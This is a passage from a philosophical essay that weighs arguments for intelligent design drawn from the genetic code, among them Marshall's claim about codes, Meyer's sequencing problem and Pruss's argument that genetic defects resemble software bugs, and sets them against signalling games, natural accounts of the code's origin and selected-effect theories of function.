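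Both critics also mention a study by Tsonis and colleagues in which DNA did not follow Zipf's law, a regular relationship between how often a word occurs and its frequency rank. This objection is weak because Morse code and bar codes are codes, and nobody requires them to follow Zipf's law.

The objection about reference weakens the comparison with language, but it doesn't explain the arbitrary step from codon to amino acid. Thaxton thinks this arbitrariness is evidence of a mind. You can write "Apples are sweet" in ink, sand or smoke, and none of these materials determines what you write. He argues that the chemistry of the bases likewise doesn't determine their order, so something outside the material must have imposed it.

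The last step doesn't follow, because natural selection can also determine the order of bases, even if the bonds between them don't. If one sequence produces a useful protein and another doesn't, organisms with the first leave more descendants, and the sequence becomes common because of its effects. Thaxton can reply that selection needs something that already reproduces. That is a serious point about the origin of life, but it is a different argument from the one about ink.

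### The codes whose origin we know

Humans made all the non-biological codes that Marshall relies on. The sample is biased towards human work, because people mostly know how a code began when other people invented it and left a record. Someone who knew only how garden ponds were made might use the same method to conclude that people dug every lake.

Marshall accepts that bee dances, birdsong and ant pheromones are codes too. As far as anyone knows, no bee planned the dance. He sets these cases aside because they are "derivatives of DNA" and asks for one example from outside the living world. He has attached a prize to the challenge, HeroX's *Evolution 2.0 Prize*, which offers up to $10 million for a chemical system that produces its own encoder, message and decoder and can represent at least 32 states. Entrants may design the experiment but not build any code into the system, and the rules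 exclude bee waggles and anything else taken directly from a living organism.

This exclusion makes sense for a prize about how the first code arose, but it doesn't work in the induction, because humans also derive from DNA. If descent from DNA disqualifies the bee dance, it also disqualifies Morse code, and Marshall has no cases left. He could correctly answer that people choose their codes deliberately while bees inherit theirs, but then all his evidence would come from a single species.

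Those human inventors all had bodies and DNA as well as minds. Marshall generalizes only the mind to other designers, although the evidence supports generalizing each trait equally well. Thaxton tries to justify this by pointing out that scientists already imagine other kinds of intelligence when they search for extraterrestrials. But his test for a cause is "uniform experience", and imagining something isn't experiencing it. He faults the theologian William Paley's version of the design argument because Paley had no uniform experience of the supernatural.

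JT, in *Bad logic does not prove God exists*, quotes Marshall's premise as a claim about all codes "we know the origin of". According to Stated Clearly's *False Claim in Evolution 2.0* (2016), the book *Evolution 2.0* drops that qualification and says "All codes are created by a conscious mind". Marshall's conclusion follows strictly from the unqualified premise, but "all codes" includes the genetic code, so the premise assumes what he set out to prove.

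Even human codes often lack a designer. Wilkins points out that natural languages developed haphazardly, and no one planned English. Its speakers had minds, but they didn't need an earlier language in which to agree on the meaning of each word.

### How a convention can begin without a language

Stated Clearly's *Claim from Evolution 2.0* (2016) describes someone called Mike who babbles "guguk" and gets candy in response. He then says it louder and more clearly, hoping for more candy. The sound has become a signal, although nobody agreed on it beforehand.

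The philosopher David Lewis analysed situations like this as signalling games in *Convention* (1969), and Brian Skyrms showed in *Signals* (2010) how evolution or simple learning could solve them. In the smallest version, the weather is rain or sun with equal probability. A sender sees the weather and shows a red or a blue card. A receiver sees only the card and packs an umbrella or a sun hat. Both win if the choice suits the weather.

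Two conventions work perfectly. Red can stand for rain and blue for sun, or the other way round. Neither is better, so the players can't choose between them by reasoning about the weather, but they can still learn one from their successes.

Suppose the sender has a box for each kind of weather, with one red and one blue ticket in it. The receiver has a box for each colour of card, with one umbrella ticket and one hat ticket. Each player draws a ticket at random, acts on it and puts it back. Whenever they win, each adds a second ticket of the same kind to the box. At first they win half of the time. Say the first win comes when it rains, the sender shows red and the receiver packs an umbrella. Their chances of winning are now:

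rain: (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or 61%

sun: (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12, or 42%

The average has risen only to 51.4%, and the players now do worse when it's sunny. But red now tends to fail in the sun, so blue is more likely to earn the next ticket in that weather. If the next win comes from sun, a blue card and a hat, the chance of winning rises to 5/9, or 56%, in either weather. In this version of the game, the success rate approaches 100% if play continues long enough.

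An early accident can decide which convention the players adopt. Once it's established, the pair will always lose if only the sender swaps the colours, so the convention tends to last. The players don't have to understand any of this. Inherited tendencies could replace the boxes, with successful pairs leaving more offspring instead of collecting more tickets.

A defender of Marshall can fairly reply that the game starts with a sender, a receiver, a shared benefit and a way of repeating what worked. His prize is for producing the encoder and decoder, and the game doesn't do that. But it does refute the claim that a code requires someone to settle its meanings in advance. The remaining question is how chemistry could have produced molecules that play the two roles and persist when they succeed.

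### Natural origins for the genetic code

Biologists have proposed four main explanations for why particular codons encode particular amino acids. The explanations are compatible, and each has some supporting evidence.

One possible origin of the code is chemical affinity. Before transfer RNA existed, certain RNA triplets may have bound certain amino acids directly. Yarus reports in *RNA-ligand chemistry* that RNA binding sites for arginine, isoleucine and tyrosine contained 2.4 times as many of the matching codons as the surrounding sequence, in a total of 517 bases. He and his colleagues later extended the work to eight amino acids, mostly by selecting the strands that bound from large pools of random RNA, and found an excess of matching triplets for six of them.

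Meyer and Nelson argue that the selection of data inflated this result. The researchers they criticise didn't test 19 sequences, 12% of the pool, that bound tryptophan but lacked the expected pattern. Those researchers had also reported in 1998 that a binding site for valine contained no matching triplets, then left valine out of their 2009 analysis, saying they couldn't determine which bases formed the site. These are reasonable criticisms of the statistics. Adding one failure to six successes and two failures wouldn't erase the pattern, though the untested sequences might weaken it. Meyer also describes a 79% failure rate in the results, so even on a favourable reading, affinity would account for only part of the code.

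Coevolution is another proposal. The early code may have covered fewer amino acids, and when cells began making a new amino acid from an existing one, the new one may have taken over some of the existing one's codons. Related amino acids should then have similar codons, and some do. Cells make asparagine from aspartic acid, and the codons for the two differ by a single letter (AAU and GAU, for example). The same is true of glutamine and glutamic acid. However, each codon has nine neighbours that differ by one letter, so some matches will occur by chance.

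The code also reduces the damage from errors. Across the codons that specify amino acids, 126 of the 183 possible changes to the third letter leave the amino acid the same, compared with eight of the 183 changes to the first letter and none of those to the second. Every codon with U in the middle specifies an amino acid that repels water, so a mistake in the first or last letter of such a codon often substitutes a similar one. Selection for reliability would explain this arrangement, but coevolution could produce some of it as a side effect, and a designer might have chosen it too, so error reduction alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

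Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, suggested that the genetic code is a "frozen accident". As TalkOrigins notes, changing the mapping now would alter every protein-coding sequence at once, so almost any change would be fatal. This explains why nearly all organisms share one code, just as the players in the card game keep theirs. It doesn't explain the regularities in the table, and the code isn't completely frozen. In human mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing compartments, UGA specifies tryptophan instead of marking the end of a protein.

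In *Modeling a Near Optimal Genetic Code* (2013), Justin Jee, Bud Mishra and colleagues try to combine these ideas in a model of how RNA signalling developed into the modern code. In their model, a code like today's probably results from selection and chance together. A model can show only that such a history is possible.

Wolf and Koonin, in *On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code*, say the origin of the machinery that translates the code is arguably the hardest problem in the study of the origin of life. Accurate translation seems to need complex molecules, which in turn seem to need accurate translation. They propose that the machinery's parts first evolved for other functions in an RNA world, a stage of early life in which RNA stored information and also sped up chemical reactions, a job proteins do now.

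Nobody has reconstructed in detail how the genetic code originated. UNC Health's *Carter Awarded $1.5 Million for Origin of Life Research* (2022) calls it deeply mysterious how nature first came to use a code. Denis Noble, an Oxford biologist and a judge of Marshall's prize, said at its launch that the origin of the code was "completely unexplained" (HeroX, *Evolution 2.0 Prize Announcement at the Royal Society*, 2019). Advocates of design are therefore right that biology has no complete account, but they disagree with most biologists about what follows.

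### Meyer's reply

Meyer's main answer to the work on chemical affinity is that it addresses the wrong problem. Even if Yarus were right about every codon, that would explain why CUU is paired with leucine, but not why a gene has its codons in an order that yields a working protein. Meyer calls this the sequencing problem, and his argument for design rests mainly on it.

The distinction is good, and it changes the subject of the debate. Whether an arbitrary mapping needs a language user is a question about the dictionary, but Meyer asks how the first useful sequences arose. That question would remain even if there were no code, since an RNA strand that copies itself doesn't have to represent anything.

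Meyer argues that natural selection can't have produced the first such strand, because selection requires copying. *A View of Life and Thought*, which doesn't argue for a designer, makes the related point that nobody has found a convincing natural example of Darwinian evolution that didn't depend on cells or on human language. Meyer adds that the best RNA copiers in the laboratory could reproduce only about 10% of themselves. That was the state of the art when he wrote in 2011, so it doesn't establish a permanent limit.

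The main question is how rare self-copying sequences are. If self-copying takes 40 bits of functional information, about one random strand in 1.1 trillion can do it, and a pool of 10 trillion strands would contain about nine. If it takes 100 bits, only about one in 10<sup>30</sup> can, and a pool that size would probably contain none. Nobody knows the true number, because nobody can count all the sequences that would work. Once a poor copier existed, selection could improve it, so the first one wouldn't need to be as complex as a modern cell. The calculation leaves out the chemistry needed to make the strands, which Meyer rightly treats as a separate problem.

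He also takes the success of experiments that try to fill this gap as evidence that intelligence is necessary, because researchers purify the ingredients, choose the conditions and select the molecules. Heavy intervention does make an experiment less relevant to the early Earth. But it doesn't show that the intervention was indispensable, just as making ice in a freezer doesn't show that ponds need a freezer to freeze. We have to judge each experiment by whether nature could have supplied the same conditions.

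### Why scientists reject intelligent design

The scientific community rejects intelligent design, including as an account of the genetic code, despite the problems that remain unsolved. The main reason is that Meyer has no independent evidence that an intelligent agent was present before the first life, and he describes no means by which it arranged the molecules. By contrast, a geologist who attributes ash to a volcano has independent evidence that volcanoes exist and of how they produce ash. A critic on a University of Waikato blog also rejects Meyer's conclusion because it lacks evidence and a mechanism.

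Meyer answers that an effect can be evidence of a cause if only one known cause can produce it. That reasoning is sound when people understand the alternatives well, but researchers are still working out the alternative processes here, so "the only known cause" may reflect how far the research has got. Thaxton acknowledges that believers saw the creator's wisdom in snowflakes until scientists explained how water crystallises. He thinks DNA is a different kind of case, and it may be, but the current lack of an explanation can't establish that.

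The biologist Dennis Venema, reviewing Meyer's *Signature in the Cell*, agreed that no one had proposed a complete mechanism for the origin of life, but objected that Meyer hadn't searched the alternatives thoroughly enough to exclude them. Meyer replied that he had given the RNA world a full chapter and had criticised the leading theory in which metabolism came first. But even a thorough search of the published theories can't rule out one that nobody has thought of yet.

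Scientists also complain that intelligent design makes no testable predictions. Meyer disputes this and cites the prediction that working proteins are extremely rare among possible amino acid sequences. Researchers can test that, but the result would tell them about proteins rather than a designer, since working proteins could be just as rare without one. A more telling test would require a prediction about what the designer would or wouldn't have done. Thaxton holds that DNA data can't identify the designer. This makes such predictions hard to derive, and it also lets defenders dismiss the objection that a competent designer would have avoided genetic defects.

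## Can code contain an error if nobody designed it?

The philosopher Alexander Pruss uses genetic defects as evidence for a designer, although critics of intelligent design cite them as evidence against one. In *Programs, Bugs, DNA and a Design Argument* (2004), he compares a defect in DNA to a bug in a computer program, and argues that a program can have bugs only if somebody meant it to do something.

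Pruss first rejects a simpler argument, that DNA must have a programmer because it is like a program and programs have programmers. He points out that some programs have no designer because other programs generate them, perhaps at random. Even if a person wrote the first program in the chain, the comparison still fails, because evolution could reasonably produce DNA without a mind and we know of no such process for computer programs. Pruss therefore needs a feature that only designed programs have. Unlike the argument from codes of known origin, his version depends on what it means for a code to be faulty.

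### Bugs, features and missing functions

Pruss helped develop Plucker, a program for reading web pages on handheld computers. One user reported a major bug: a black dot appeared at the end of a document. Another user answered that the dot was a feature. It marked where the previous screen had ended, so that readers could find the new text. Pruss had seen the code that drew the dot, and he closed the report. A different user complained that Plucker didn't fill the expandable screen of a new device. Nobody had written code to do that, so this was a missing function, not a bug.

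Whether people like a behaviour doesn't determine whether it is a bug or a feature. Microsoft Word used to guess that a user was writing a letter and offer to help, which annoyed many people but was still a feature. A bug that made the offer disappear after three appearances might have pleased most users.

The code alone doesn't determine what counts as a bug either. Suppose another programmer copies code from an old project and accidentally includes the lines that draw the black square. The new program is byte-for-byte identical to Plucker, but the square is a feature in Plucker and a bug in the new program. The only difference is what the programmers intended. Pruss allows that social expectations may matter too, since a crash can be a bug even if a careless programmer didn't mind it. But intentions still count, because a computer virus that fails to crash its target may have a bug.

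Pruss then imagines that cosmic rays strike a hard drive and happen to write a program. The drive's owner could say whether the program did what she wanted, but not whether an unwanted behaviour was a bug. Some of the code might look like a mistake, and Pruss calls this a bug*, meaning something that would look like a bug if a programmer had written it.

This example relies on the difference between evidence that something is a bug and what makes it one. The user who defended the black square probably hadn't read the code or asked the developers. He saw that the square was useful and inferred that it was deliberate. Its usefulness was good evidence, but the square was a feature because the developers intended it, and a scrolling error could have produced an equally useful one.

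Pruss's view is plausible for ordinary software. Baker (2009) points out in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* that a mark on paper could exist in a world where nobody had beliefs or intentions, but a signature could not. On Pruss's view, a bug is like a signature because it also couldn't exist in such a world.

### From bugs to genetic defects

In a cleft palate, the two sides of the roof of the mouth don't join. When the cause is genetic, the body has followed its DNA and the result is still a defect. Pruss distinguishes this from a departure from the DNA, which he compares to a hardware error. A cell departs from the DNA in this way when it inserts the wrong amino acid.

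People also lack prehensile tails, which would help them look after twins or use a mouse while typing with both hands. Yet nobody calls the lack of a tail a genetic defect. Pruss imagines a poor area where a tail would get someone a job and save them from starvation. A surgeon who attached one might improve the patient's life as much as a surgeon who closed a cleft palate, but only the second would be correcting a defect. The cleft palate is like a bug in code, while the lack of a tail is like a missing function.

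His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A program can have bugs, as distinct from features and missing functions, only because somebody designed it.
2. DNA can have defects, as distinct from merely lacking something useful.
3. DNA is also like a program in directing a complex system.
4. So DNA is probably designed.

Pruss doesn't deny evolution. If DNA evolved, he says, its designer must have been able to foresee or steer the results of about a billion years of natural processes.

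Pruss considers the objection that genetic defects are only a matter of opinion. If so, his argument fails, but so does the distinction between treating patients and enhancing them, which health insurers and medical ethics rely on. Another objection is that a defect is just a rare trait, but then Einstein's intelligence was a defect, assuming it was genetic. A third is that if God created everything, God intended the features we call defects, so they aren't really defects. Pruss answers that a programmer with a deadline can intend to release a program without intending its bugs. He mostly leaves to other writers the separate question of why a perfectly good God, who doesn't have a programmer's limitations, would permit defects.

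Another objection comes from Aristotle's view that each kind of organism has a nature, which sets a standard for its members without a designer. Pruss replies that we would then need to explain why a new nature appears when one species evolves into another. He doubts that science could explain this, and thinks the only alternative is to appeal to an intelligent agent.

### Errors that come from natural selection

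On a rival account, the standard comes from a part's history. Biologists often explain a trait by one of its effects. For example, they say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies (Garson, 2024). If stripes protected a zebra's ancestors and helped them leave more offspring, that explains why the zebra has stripes, even though its own stripes can't cause themselves.

Ruth Millikan developed this idea in a 1984 book, and Neander defended a version of it in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). On their account, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured that kind of part in the organism's ancestors. The part malfunctions when it can't produce that effect. *Teleological Notions in Biology*, a *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry revised in 2026, explains that such an account should also distinguish functions from lucky benefits. Noses support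 glasses, for example, but they didn't evolve for that reason.

The account handles both of Pruss's cases. A closed palate keeps food out of the nose and helps a baby suck. If palates spread among our ancestors because they did these things, a cleft palate malfunctions when it doesn't do them. A person without a prehensile tail has no part failing to do its job. Our distant ancestors did have tails, so the account must limit how far back the relevant history goes. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that only recent selection counts, but some critics still find the boundary too vague.

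This account also covers mistakes in using the genetic code. When a synthetase joins the wrong amino acid to a transfer RNA, it fails to do what earlier synthetases were selected for. The first molecules to play this role had no such history, so on this account they couldn't have made errors.

Paul Davies objects that if something is a palate only because it does a palate's job, a cleft palate isn't a palate, and so can't be a malfunctioning one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers that structure also helps determine what kind of part something is. That seems right, since doctors identify a cleft palate by where it is and how it develops.

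### Lucy and Dr. Evil

Pruss gives his longest reply to the objection that natural selection might supply a standard of correctness. He starts with a version on which a stretch of DNA is correct if selection has favoured it. In his first example, Lucy has a new gene that gives her sharper sight than any human before her. Selection hasn't yet had a chance to favour the gene, so it doesn't count as correct on this version.

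Counting future selection doesn't help. Suppose Dr. Evil forces people with hereditary blindness to have children. The genes that cause their blindness would then count as correct, even before he began, because they were going to spread.

Pruss next allows that an improvement to a selected ability counts as correct, which covers Lucy's sharper sight. But if none of her ancestors could see, her sight would count as abnormal. A defender could say that an abnormality is a disorder only if it reduces reproduction. Pruss objects that a cleft palate would then not be a disorder if it didn't reduce reproduction, however much suffering it caused.

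These replies work against the versions he states, but mostly don't apply to Millikan's and Neander's. They judge a part by whether it does what parts of its kind were selected for, and don't require every gene to have been selected. Lucy's eyes do what eyes were selected for. If she is the first in her line to see, her sight has no selected function yet, so it can't be failing to perform one. A cleft palate still malfunctions in someone who has ten children, because the standard comes from what palates did for that person's ancestors.

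If Dr. Evil's programme ran for thousands of generations, blindness would spread because of its own effects, and the account might then imply that seeing had become a malfunction. Pruss notes that ruling out artificial selection wouldn't solve this problem, because a mindless robot could do the same thing. A defender can deny that the first blind parents were healthy, but may have to accept this odd conclusion about their remote descendants.

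Pruss also argues that our idea of a disorder has more to do with an organism's flourishing than with its reproductive success. An animal that breeds well in captivity might become common through factory farming even as each animal's life gets worse. But flourishing alone can't define a disorder. Lacking wings is not a disorder, even though wings might improve our lives. The brain's pain centre makes us feel bad, yet it is a normal part of us.

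Pruss doesn't test the two standards together. If a genetic disorder is an inherited malfunction that harms the person who has it, then lacking wings isn't a disorder, because nothing malfunctions. Neither is having a pain centre, which does what it was selected for. A cleft palate that causes suffering is a disorder, whatever its effect on reproduction. This definition gives the answers Pruss wants in these cases without mentioning a designer.

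### A duplicate with no history

The best-known difficulty for the selected-effect account of function is the case of an accidental duplicate. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree in a swamp into an exact replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but he has no ancestors, so on the selected-effect account pumping isn't its function, and if it stopped, he would die without any organ having malfunctioned.

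Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) accepts that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to somebody's interests. On this view, if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Many readers will find this hard to believe. Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* argues that the case is no objection at all to the related theory that selection gives thoughts their content. Peters's *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (2014) rejects the common defence that such theories concern real organisms and Swampman is fictional.

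Some accounts of function avoid the problem by not requiring ancestors. Brains Blog's *Rethinking Functions* (2024) defends an account on which a trait's function is its regular contribution to goals such as survival, so Swampman's heart could soon have one. Robert Cummins analyses a part's function as what it contributes to the abilities of a larger system. His account has no room for malfunction, so a heart that can't pump enough blood because of a hole lacks that function.

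Pruss can't easily use the Swampman objection against Millikan, because his own example of a program written by cosmic rays has the same structure. He holds that two identical programs can differ in whether they contain a bug, since only one had a designer. Millikan similarly holds that one of two identical bodies can contain a malfunction while the other doesn't, because only one had ancestors. Anyone who accepts Pruss's claim can hardly reject Millikan's just because the two bodies are identical.

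### Kripke's machine that fell from the sky

Saul Kripke made a related point about machines in a footnote to his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and developed it in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains. A calculator that multiplies will eventually break, like every physical machine, and some numbers are too large for it. Suppose "nultiplication" gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. If every number entered is below the limit, the two operations always give the same answers. What makes the calculator a multiplier and not a nultiplier?

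If a machine multiplies small numbers but gives zero for larger ones, the zero is a malfunction only if the machine is supposed to multiply. That is the point in question, so we can't settle it by saying that the machine would multiply larger numbers too if it didn't malfunction. According to Kripke, a machine therefore malfunctions only relative to a program. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) gives the example of a stuck gear, which could be what a sufficiently odd program requires. A commenter on the post mentions the fuse, which people design to blow. We can use the designers' intentions to decide which program is the standard for an ordinary calculator, but nothing settles this for a machine that fell from the sky.

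This supports Pruss's premise about programs. Stabler (1987) disputes Kripke's argument in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, claiming that the standard account of computing can avoid the problem without circularity. But even if Kripke is right, his argument doesn't support Pruss's conclusion. It implies that if nobody designed DNA, nothing in its physics makes one result an error. Someone who doesn't already believe in a designer could conclude that DNA contains no errors in this sense, which contradicts Pruss's second premise.

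Kripke himself argues against the theory that the mind is like a program that the brain runs. Burgess adds that even if a god had made the brain, we would need to know what the god intended before we could say which program the brain should follow. Feser, who believes in God, rejects the idea that God programmed the brain, because the meaning of our thoughts would then be in God and not in us.

Kripke's argument also threatens selected-effect functions. Burgess thinks Darwinians can say that the heart pumps blood but not that it is for pumping blood. Feser reports an argument by Jeff Buechner that for any program natural selection might have given the brain, another would have had equal survival value. This is a serious problem for using selection to say exactly what a brain computes, but a less serious one for using it to say what a palate is for. A sceptic could invent a function for the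 palate with an exception for one particular baby, but closed palates helped the baby's ancestors survive, and no such exception did.

### Where the argument can fail

Pruss expected critics to dispute mainly whether DNA really has defects of the relevant kind. The inference from such defects to a designer is more vulnerable. It assumes that because intentions separate bugs from missing functions in software, they must also do so in DNA. Someone who accepts selected-effect functions can agree with everything Pruss writes about the program Plucker, and agree that a cleft palate is objectively a defect, but hold that the standard for palates comes from natural selection among our ancestors rather than from a designer's intentions, which set the standard for programs.

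Pruss's distinction between evidence and truth also undermines his own argument. He considers the objection that the argument is circular, since we would have to know about the designer before we could know that anything was a genetic defect. He replies that users can recognise a bug without consulting the programmer. They can, but they already know that Plucker had programmers, so its behaviour is evidence of what those people intended. In the program written by cosmic rays, the same behaviour would be evidence only of a bug*. If a defect requires a designer's intention, then examining a cleft palate can't tell us whether it is a defect or only looks like one, and if it doesn't require that intention, a defect isn't evidence of a designer.

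The two accounts differ on programs that nobody wrote. Researchers have evolved programs by simulated natural selection, and Pruss thinks the word "bug" wouldn't apply to such programs. On the selected-effect account, a routine in one of these programs could malfunction by failing to do what earlier versions survived for doing. The researchers also choose what to select for, so their intentions provide a standard for the program's output even though they didn't write its code. Similarly, developers want correct sums and can train a language model to produce them, so 36 + 59 = 94 is an error by their standard, although nobody designed the steps that the model uses to add.
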